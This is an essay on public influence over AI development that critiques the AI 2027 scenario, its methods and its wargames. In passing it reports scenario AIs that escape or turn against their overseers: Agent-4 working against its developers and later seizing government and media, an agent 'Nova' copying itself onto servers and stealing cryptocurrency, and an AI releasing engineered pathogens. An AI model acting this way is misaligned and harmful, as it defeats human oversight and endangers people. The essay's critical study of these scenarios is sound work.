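| Five times faster | About 8 weeks | About 12 days | An emergency court order |
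| As in *AI 2027* | 9 months | 2 months | An injunction or a White House agreement |
| Five times slower | 45 months | 10 months | A federal law with an 18-month delay |

In the slowest case, superintelligence arrives in December 2030, after Americans have voted in a presidential election and another midterm. The copyright suit against Anthropic, the California law and the actors' strike would each have fit easily within the 45 months, but not within the ten months after the leak.

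A smaller difference in speed could also decide whether a law comes into force in time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. At that rate, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in the middle of 2029. A SAFE AI Act passed in the spring of 2027 would be fully in force by the autumn of 2028, more than half a year before superintelligence. By July 2026 they put the pace at about 75 percent, and the November update made a long delay look even less likely.

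Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. By that description, it predicts a passive public in one of the faster futures its writers had in mind in 2025, and most of the others gave courts and legislatures more time.

A slower intelligence explosion would let employees keep their leverage for longer and give a state time to pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one, but it would also give companies longer to lobby, appeal and get Congress to override the states. If nobody outside the company learned that the explosion had begun, 45 months could pass with no more action than there would have been in nine.

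## Do publics outside the United States matter to the outcome?

About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States. They can't vote for its president or Congress, and few of them could sue an American company over an AI it hasn't released. They would mostly have to influence an intelligence explosion in California through their own governments. Some critics of AGI scenarios object that these governments barely appear, and the people they govern appear even less, so the future depends on Washington, Beijing, and one company in San Francisco.

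### One sentence for Europe

In an April 2025 commentary on *AI 2027*, the technology commentator David Orban told European readers that the scenario ignored every country except the United States and China, and gave the European Union only one sentence of feeble protest. He thought this narrow focus suited the scenario's purpose, because its writers expected AI to matter more than anything else in the next few years.

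*AI 2027* includes a little more about other countries than Orban suggested. According to a footnote, the EU is behind because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. In August 2027, Washington gives its Five Eyes intelligence allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to some copies of Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. In the slowdown ending, some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, but Europe's AI still isn't good enough. Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" but is not shown taking any. In the race ending, the rest of the world watches the American and Chinese arms buildup "in horror". It later accepts AI-run industrial zones on its own land because early investors in them have become trillionaires.

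Orban's count was too low, but his point holds for ordinary people. The scenario gives OpenBrain's approval ratings among Americans but includes no polls from other countries. No foreign electorate votes out its government over AI. Even at the October 2027 summits, the largest foreign intervention in the story, leaders only demand a pause and don't threaten to act if OpenBrain continues.

Chinese readers responded to the scenario within a day, but little published criticism of it seems to have come from Africa, Latin America or India, the places it covers most briefly.

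### The Chinese public

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) examined nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from the first few days after the scenario came out. A thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had more than 155,000 views, and many of its contributors complained of bias against China. Some dismissed the forecast as "semi-science fiction" that might be meant to influence American policy. One reader of the analysis said Chinese readers would see the plot about stealing OpenBrain's model as more "China bad" noise, and thought a story in which Chinese companies competed by building good models would have worked better.

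These complaints are mostly about how the scenario portrays the Chinese state. The scenario covers the Chinese people even less. Between 2026 and 2030 it follows Party leaders, spies and engineers, and includes almost nothing on how other people in China feel about AI or about losing their jobs to it. The main exception is the AI-assisted democracy protests of 2030.

Some Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* included even less. One video guide skipped the scenario's 2030 protests, and an article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, left China out of its timeline. The analysis suggests that writers were probably censoring themselves, since the *AI 2027* website was still accessible in China.

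Chinese citizens have put pressure on their government without help from a superintelligence. In late November 2022, people in many cities protested against the country's strict Covid controls, and in early December the government dropped most of them. The virus was already spreading despite the controls and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have hastened a change that was coming anyway. Still, a forecaster could reasonably have included some Chinese unrest before 2030.

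*AI 2027* may also have put the Chinese leadership's embrace of AI too late. In the scenario, the General Secretary distrusts software companies until mid-2026, when he commits to a national push for AGI. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure. One Chinese blogger, listing the scenario's milestones, joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule.

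The public could matter more if cities are encouraged to use AI than in a secret race to superintelligence. People are more likely to form opinions about an AI that runs their local services than about one in a guarded compound beside a nuclear power plant, which is where China puts its best chips in the scenario.

### A fifth of the world's computing power

The scenario may leave other countries out because of how it distributes AI computing power, though it never argues that they are irrelevant. In August 2027, American companies have 70 percent of the world's total, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, and China has 10 percent.

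In the scenario, American companies have 70 percent of the world's computing power and China has 10 percent. The scenario doesn't mention the remaining 20 percent, which is as much as OpenBrain has. Much of it would be hard to combine because it would be spread over many countries. When the American government consolidates its companies' computing power in the slowdown ending, it can easily integrate only 50 of the 70 percentage points. If the other countries did equally well, they could pool about 14 percent of the world's total. That is nearly twice the 7.5 percent used by DeepCent, the Chinese company that worries Washington.

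A coalition that began with publicly available models would still be in a weak position. By August, AI is speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25-fold and DeepCent's 10-fold, and DeepCent got there with a stolen copy of Agent-2. The coalition would fall further behind every week. It would have a better chance of influencing the outcome if its members withheld something that American companies needed.

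### What other countries could withhold

The most obvious way publics outside the United States could matter is through the supply of chips. In the scenario, the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips in August 2027. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips.

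But OpenBrain would keep the chips it already had. Suppose American computing power would otherwise double in a year, and a Taiwanese cutoff removed 80 percent of the new chips. If the cutoff began in March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives, American companies would have about 32 percent less computing power in December than otherwise. If it began with the leak in October, the shortfall would be about 9 percent. The real effect would be smaller at first, because chips that had already left Taiwan would still be reaching data centers. An embargo on new lithography machines would take even longer to have an effect, since chipmakers have to install the machines before they produce anything. Refusing to repair existing machines would work faster.

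A public would also have to persuade its government to do this. The Dutch government has used this power against China, keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of the country since 2019, but it acted under American pressure and Dutch voters played little part in the decision. Using the same power against the United States would be much harder, partly because the machines contain American components.

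Taiwan's public has forced its government to back down before. In 2014, students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks and stopped it from ratifying a trade agreement with China. But if Taiwanese voters cut off American AI companies, they would risk losing the American support they count on against a Chinese invasion. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks are calling for action against the island at that same time.

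Voters with a say over an important AI input aren't necessarily worried about AI. South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips require, but South Koreans seem unusually relaxed about the technology. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that only 16 percent of them were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with 50 percent of Americans and a median of 34 percent across the 25 countries surveyed.

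China has shown how fast a government can get results by withholding an input. On October 9, 2025, it announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. By October 30, it had agreed to a truce with the United States. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Those three weeks would fit within the two months between the leak and the loss of control in *AI 2027*.

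Europe and China both demand a pause in October 2027, and between them they control lithography machines and most of the world's rare earth processing. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why they wouldn't use either as leverage. One possible answer is that a shortage would take too long to slow OpenBrain down, but a threat can change a government's mind before the shortage arrives. Another is that the White House could treat such a threat as a further reason to race. Either way, the rare earths episode is evidence about governments rather than publics, since Chinese citizens hadn't marched to demand export controls.

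European regulators also control access to a large market. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it had made changes, but it kept developing new models. Losing access to Europe would threaten the scenario's OpenBrain even less, because it already keeps its best models out of the EU. It earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing power. If a quarter of its revenue came from Europe (an invented figure), losing that market would cost it about $9 billion, or a little over a fifth of its computing bill, and investors could probably cover the loss.

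Foreign publics have had their clearest successes in opposing data center sites. In March 2022, a local party that opposed Meta's plan for a huge data center won the council elections in the Dutch town of Zeewolde, and Meta abandoned the project that summer. In Chile, residents of Santiago objected to the amount of water a Google data center would use. An environmental court partly reversed the project's permit in 2024, and Google restarted the application with a different cooling system. But sites are the input OpenBrain could most easily replace, because a company can usually find another one and OpenBrain's own campuses are in the United States.

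### Ten endings from Brussels

Other countries have a much larger role in CFG's European scenarios. The five scenarios vary in how fast AI improves and in whether one organization or many control it, and each has two endings. The table summarizes what ordinary people do in them.

| Scenario | What people do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | In one ending, they protest in major capitals after a wave of AI-assisted hacking | Governments ban open release of the largest models, but nobody can recall those already online |
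| Big AI | They come to depend on AI assistants; in one ending, some protest over lost jobs and exclusion | No policy change by the end of the story |
| Diplomacy | They demand oversight after an AI escapes, and millions avoid using AI | The US and China limit public releases; one ending has a global licensing treaty |
| Arms race | They protest in several countries against secret state projects | "Little effect" |
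| Take-off | They protest after terrorists use AI to design a virus | Stronger biosecurity, while AI development continues |

European governments are far more active in "Arms race" than in *AI 2027*. Britain and India try to bring the United States and China to the negotiating table, but the United States refuses. In one ending, China later blockades Taiwan and a nuclear standoff follows. The EU and several neutral countries mediate, and a multinational group stations inspectors at data centers and chip plants. The EU then argues that it can't monitor technology it doesn't understand, and the United States and China agree to let it build its own advanced AI.

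The EU does less well in an ending called "Silicon blackmail". Three American companies hint that they might leave Europe unless it weakens its rules. The European Commission refuses, the companies begin suspending their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running. Here the companies have the leverage, contrary to the usual argument about market access, because a large market gives regulators influence only while sellers need its customers more than those customers need the product.

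"Diplomacy" comes closest to what critics of the passive public want. An AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. People are frightened, and the US President calls on American companies to pause further deployments. In 2029 the American and Chinese governments agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. The companies can still develop such models internally, so even this scenario's mobilized public doesn't stop the research. In the more hopeful ending, dozens of countries later sign a treaty that taxes licensed AI companies at 25 percent and shares the money according to population and development needs.

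CFG lists "Public concern drives government action" among the assumptions behind its "Diplomacy" scenario, so the scenario can't be evidence for that claim. CFG also chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so we can't infer how likely protest is to succeed from the number of scenarios in which it does.

In the CFG scenarios where AI research speeds up most, the public is nearly as weak as in *AI 2027*. Protesters in "Arms race" get almost nothing, and in one ending of "Take-off" many people partly withdraw from civic life, distracted by entertainment that AI companies have made. This agreement is less impressive because the two groups didn't work entirely separately. CFG thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their input, though it notes that the people it thanks don't necessarily endorse the result. CFG's scenarios, written from a European perspective, give governments outside the United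 States larger roles than *AI 2027* does, but they don't give those countries' citizens a reliable way to stop an intelligence explosion.

### London and Beijing in November 2026

Britain began to seek a larger role in November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

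British campaigners could claim some credit for this, since ControlAI had lobbied Parliament and PauseAI had marched through London before Burnham acted. But the timing alone doesn't show that they influenced him. He could have acted because of expert warnings, the incidents of 2026 or the chance to lead on an issue during the G20 presidency.

Burnham's next decision better indicates how much pressure he feels. A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles first. A government that feared its voters on this issue would probably have moved faster to legislate. British voters can press their own MPs for a bill, but an international agreement also needs the consent of governments they didn't elect.

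The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, went further, warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

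In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary becomes frightened of misaligned AI in November 2027, when Chinese safety researchers present their case to him. The essay in the Party's theory journal came out a year before that date. It is good evidence that people close to the leadership take the danger seriously, but almost no evidence about the Chinese public, because the Party decides what the journal prints.

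The essay could still make the American public more powerful. The White House in *AI 2027* justifies ignoring voters by saying that America will lose to China if it stops. That argument is weaker when the rival openly fears losing control of AI. In the race ending, China's concessions and American support for negotiations do not persuade the President, but both come when OpenBrain is close to victory. An offer made in early 2027, before anyone was so far ahead, would give members of Congress something specific to ask him to accept.

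The Manchester Compact might also be ready in time to affect the outcome. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so in the scenario they could meet within weeks of the leak. They would already have a text to sign, whereas European leaders in *AI 2027* have to organize their summits after they learn about Agent-4. The compact would apply to Agent-4 only if its rules on disclosure and independent checks covered models that a company uses internally.

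## Does the scenario form favor stories about elites?

*AI 2027* gives voters, judges, unions and foreign publics only small parts. This may reflect a judgment that what each group could do would not be enough, which critics can test against events in 2027. Or the method used to write the scenario may push such groups into the background whatever its writers believe. In that case, the small part unions play is no evidence that they would fail.

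### Written twice, period by period

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending and explored many other branches. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and other parties through a crisis. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts on AI governance and technical AI work. Scott Alexander rewrote the material to make it livelier.

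A writer who always picks the most likely next step can miss the most likely story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mass campaign against AI has a 45 percent chance of forming by the spring of 2027, and that if it forms, it has an 80 percent chance of winning a halt that autumn. If it doesn't form, three outcomes are equally likely that autumn. The writer assumes no campaign forms, because that is more likely, and is left with three stories, each with an overall chance of about 18 percent. That choice rules out the story in which the campaign forms and wins, which has a 36 percent chance.

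Starting over gives a team the chance to catch such a mistake. With other numbers, the same procedure would leave out a lucky break for OpenBrain, so it isn't biased against the public in particular. It works against anything that looks unlikely at first and becomes powerful later, as many successful movements did.

Still, AI 2027 follows a slow, scattered cause when its writers thought one mattered. By the time the story reaches 2027, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years. In mid-2026 their superiors debate whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, and the spies steal Agent-2 the following February. A box explains that about 25 servers each leak 4 percent of the model and that the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The writers could have built up to a strike or a lawsuit in the same way, but they gave the 10,000 marchers in Washington half a sentence.

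That difference in detail may reflect what the writers know. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland did research on AI robustness and is a top-ranked forecaster, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student and former AI policy fellow. When the *AI 2027* team sought more players for its exercise in 2025, it invited people "involved in AI policy". But ignorance of politics can't be the whole explanation, because Thomas Larsen, another of the writers, had founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI legislation. The team's low opinion of Congress may have come from that experience.

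### Three hundred thousand copies, one character

A writer can describe a president's choice between two options in one paragraph, but a nation of more than 300 million people rarely chooses anything at one time and place, except in an election. It would be natural for the writer to summarize public opinion with a poll number and return to decisions in the White House.

Yet *AI 2027* has few characters in the usual sense, and none of its people has a name. Its main actors are organizations, and the most important is a crowd, the 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Employees at OpenBrain say "Agent-4 did this" to mean the whole collective. So *AI 2027* already has a way to put a crowd at the center of its plot. The copies think alike and work together, which Americans in general don't, but unions, parties and campaign groups exist to make large numbers of people act together, and the scenario has very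 little about any of them.

Passivity in the text is also not always a considered forecast. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back in the slowdown ending. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it should know that the humans have caught it, but it lets them lock its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection in a reply that the *AI 2027* team republished. He had already thought of it but left the story unchanged because he could see several ways it might make sense. Agent-4 might have been much better at research than at office politics, or the committee might have acted before it could react. If he could keep a superhuman AI passive on those grounds, he could easily do the same with the public.

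A single storyline also puts anyone who wants to stop something at a disadvantage. OpenBrain can continue its research without anything unusual happening, whereas a halt requires a particular event. The team's rule of leaving out any shock that is less likely than not makes this worse. If the public had a 50 percent chance of forcing a halt, spread evenly over ten routes such as a court order, a strike or a vote in Congress, the writers would reject every route.

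*AI 2027* acknowledges that guessing a superhuman AI's strategy is difficult, like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. To keep the story concrete, it uses one plausible strategy to represent the many the AI might choose. It could have used one plausible lawsuit or strike in the same way, to represent the many ways people might stop OpenBrain. That choice would have required a belief that a halt by some route was likely, which is a matter of the forecasters' judgment rather than the scenario form.

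### Who gets a seat

The tabletop exercises may have shaped the story before it was written, because each one starts with a list of roles. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* gives the US president, China and the chief executive of a leading AI company as examples. The team hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version. The public would then take part, but mostly by playing the roles of more powerful actors.

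In 2025, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler joined a crisis simulation with about a dozen participants. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he recalls playing the AI, across the table from the players acting as the President and his chief of staff. One man played the entire "AI safety ecosystem". In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival describes offering players in Munich a choice of roles that included Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk and *The New York Times*.

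The public does have a role in a version that a Montréal group advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, but shares it with the press. The other roles are the US government, a leading AI company, China and the AIs. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

None of these lists includes courts or unions. The lists all date from after the scenario came out, so they don't settle which roles were included in the 25 exercises before it. But Adler mentions that each player took a character with influence over AI development, and that rule probably applied to the earlier exercises too. The rule is a sensible way to choose a dozen roles, but it assumes an answer to the critics' question of who has influence. An exercise in which nobody plays an electrician, for example, won't show players that electricians matter.

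The starting date has a similar effect. According to the scenario's website, which Parzival quotes, play begins in April 2027, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end in superintelligence. The team chose April as the last month in which its story felt anything like a robust prediction, and thought major government intervention before then was unlikely. By that point a company already has its data centers and is losing its need for human researchers, so play begins after the public's best opportunities have passed.

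Research on forecasting gives a reason to care about which groups have a player. In 2011, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong published a study of nine real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and the occupation of a gallery by protesting artists. Participants who thought carefully about each side's position before predicting the outcome were right about a third of the time, compared with 28 percent for guessing. When groups of students took the roles and argued with one another, they reached the real outcome 60 percent of the time.

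If those results carry over, the exercises use the better method, role-play, for presidents and chief executives, and the worse one for judges and unions, whose behavior the facilitator has to guess. Green and Armstrong studied disputes among a few organized parties, not the arrival of superintelligence. But students played nurses and artists in their research, so a game can include workers and protesters.

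How a player fills a role can also change the ending. In one run of the project's exercise, an unusually cautious and competent American administration led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious power, and the AIs won easily.

Experienced players can also forget about the public. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a human security council and an AI-run one each worked through a crisis over Taiwan. The AI council proposed evacuation plans and a communications campaign to win support at home and abroad. The human council had not thought of these ideas, but its members said afterward that they would probably have considered them, and often adopted them, if a staff member had raised them. This was only one exercise, but critics suspect something similar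 happened with *AI 2027*.

Some organizers leave the public out because they want to study something else. In the "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND, an American policy research organization, every participant plays a member of the National Security Council's top committee and helps recommend a response to the President. This is a reasonable way to study the committee, but it can't show whether the committee would get its way.

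### When the public does get a seat

Adding a team called "The Public" doesn't solve the problem by itself. D. Scott Phoenix included one in *The Endgame*, an AI role-playing game for about 40 people. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer who attended a playtest, reports that the public's three players spent two of the three rounds grumbling and worrying, then tried to launch some sort of coup against the US government, which the game left unresolved. An earlier version also included the European Union, whose players found little to do.

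The rules let the public team call a strike or back a candidate but gave it no votes, money or members, so the players had no obvious moves between complaint and revolution. Three people at a table can also agree on a coup far more easily than a country can, so such a team could overstate the public's power as easily as understate it. The designer calls the public the hardest part of the game to model. One remedy in the post is to replace the team with individual labor, human rights and anti-AI leaders, each with power over a set of people.

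The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, has run exercises with a much wider range of people. According to a description quoted in *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, the center held five exercises about an authoritarian president in May and June 2024. The 175 participants included labor leaders, faith leaders and grassroots activists as well as former governors and generals. They represented Congress, the judiciary, state and local governments, the news media and parts of civil society. The organizers wanted to know whether democratic institutions could resist a president, so they needed people to play those institutions. An exercise about whether anyone could stop OpenBrain would need a similar range of participants.

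Campaigners can lose a scenario game even when they have the leading roles. *AGI animals wargame* reports that 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 to play through the arrival of AGI. Great-power actions and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. Mass mobilization struggled against political crackdowns, and governments facing a risk of war worried more about unrest than about the campaigners' demands. Animal welfare is easier to ignore in a crisis than human survival, and the result depends partly on how the organizers thought governments would behave. Still, the game counts against the idea that movements look weak in these exercises only because nobody plays them.

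### Everyone else stands still

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related complaint in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). He argued that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet an infographic in the scenario implies that cures for cancer and even aging will exist by 2029. Buterin thinks people with such medicine would be much harder to kill with the engineered diseases that the AI releases in the scenario's race ending.

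Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. All three defenses would lower that number to one or less, too few for an epidemic to grow. Buterin doesn't expect people to win a biological war with a superintelligence, but he thinks the risk of an attack partly failing could deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

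Ordinary people could do more than protest. Towns could install sensors and air filters, and people could use their own devices to run AIs that are loyal to them and warn them of manipulation. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put better filters in buildings.

The plan works only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and it doesn't dominate what people read and hear. In the race ending, the AI has captured government and media by early 2030. The cures of 2029 would come too late, because the AI would already influence who received them and what anyone installed. People would have to build most of these defenses before December 2027, while they still had control.

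Buterin expects AI to advance more slowly than in the scenario and says his case is stronger the slower that progress is. If everything important happened within one election cycle, he would concentrate on giving politicians, civil servants and programmers good defenses against manipulation. So on the scenario's timetable, a critic who wants power spread widely would also focus on a small group of decision-makers, because time is short.

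The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a closer race, in which two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. This partly answers Buterin's objection that nobody keeps up with the leader. But the rivals are also AI companies, and adding them gives the public no new powers.

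### Stories in which people stop something

Yitz (2025), whom Kokotajlo's team calls Yitzi, posted *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* three days after *AI 2027* came out. The scenario includes three shocks, one of them public protest. It accepts most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. Yitz doesn't consider this the most likely future, and offers it as a proof of concept for readers who think the outcome of *AI 2027* is inevitable.

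It is much shorter and less detailed than the original, an 11-minute read without the research supplements. But it is also a timeline of the next few years, and protest in it affects when superhuman AI arrives. It is weaker evidence that protest would work, because a market crash and a conflict over Taiwan slow the industry at the same time.

Jack London made organized workers far more powerful in *The Iron Heel* (1908), a novel written as a memoir from the near future, with footnotes by a historian living centuries later. In the story, Germany and the United States declare war on each other in December 1912. Within an hour, socialists in both countries call a general strike. Work stops, and the governments have to give up the war. London could easily narrate the actions of millions of people because he gave them an organization and a leader, Ernest Everhard, whose decisions the reader can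 follow.

*The Iron Heel* has dates, footnotes and a ruthless elite, much like *AI 2027*, but it also has a general strike that stops a war between the United States and Germany, so the form doesn't rule out an active public. A convincing story about an active public can still be a poor forecast. When war came in 1914, most of Europe's large socialist parties supported their own governments.

### October 2027 with an organized public

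The following rewrite is an invented illustration, not a forecast. It keeps the technology, the leaked memo, DeepCent's two-month lag and the ten members of the Oversight Committee from *AI 2027*.

The only change comes a year earlier. In late 2026, groups that have won votes against data centers form a coalition with two unions and some of the Washington marchers. They hire a small staff and some lawyers, and agree on one demand: if a company's own researchers report that an AI is working against them, the company must stop using it until outsiders have examined it.

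When the *New York Times* publishes the memo, the coalition repeats its demand that afternoon. It then has several ways to put pressure on the committee:

| Action | What it needs | How it could change votes |
|---|---|---|
| Make the committee publish each member's vote | Help from Congress, or another leak | Officials have to defend their choice under their own names |
| Persuade 41 senators to block a spending bill until Agent-4 stops | An unfinished budget, and senators willing to risk a government shutdown | The President may tell his officials on the committee to accept a halt |
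| Ask a state attorney general to seek an emergency court order | The memo, a law that OpenBrain may have broken and a willing judge | Executives who vote to continue may soon be defying a court |
| Persuade OpenBrain's employees to threaten a walkout | Employees who want a halt and whom the company still needs | Company leaders fear more leaks and the loss of their staff |
| Ask data center electricians to refuse work | Union members willing to lose pay and face a lawsuit | Racing ahead looks less certain to succeed |

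The timing of the spending bill is plausible, because the federal budget year begins on October 1 and Congress has often not finished the budget by then. Publishing votes might be the easiest of these changes, since it would require no new law and no loss of pay.

The coalition's greatest difficulty might be the chief executive's compromise. In *AI 2027*, he pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4, while research continues at almost full speed. This could satisfy a public that only wanted some kind of action. A coalition with a written demand could answer within the hour that the compromise doesn't meet it, because Agent-4 would still be running.

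Six members are ready to vote for continuing and four for stopping. If one of the six changes sides, the vote is tied, and the scenario gives no rule for a tie. If two change sides, the committee stops Agent-4. Suppose the four hold firm and each of the six decides independently. If the coalition has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of the six, the chance that at least two switch is 11 percent. That rises to 34 percent if the chance of persuading each is 20 percent, and to 58 percent if it is 30 percent. The coalition therefore needs only about a 27 percent chance of persuading each member to make a halt more likely than not.

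Real committee members wouldn't decide independently. One defection might encourage another, or fear of China might pull one of the four the other way. The President could also replace officials who wavered. But China joins the call for a pause that same month, so a member who wanted to change sides could argue that stopping wouldn't necessarily give China the lead.

To include such a coalition, *AI 2027* would have had to introduce it in 2026 and follow it for a year, as it does with the Chinese spies. The coalition could still have lost. OpenBrain's worried researchers lose the vote in the race ending, but readers learn what they asked for, what their opponents said and why they lost.
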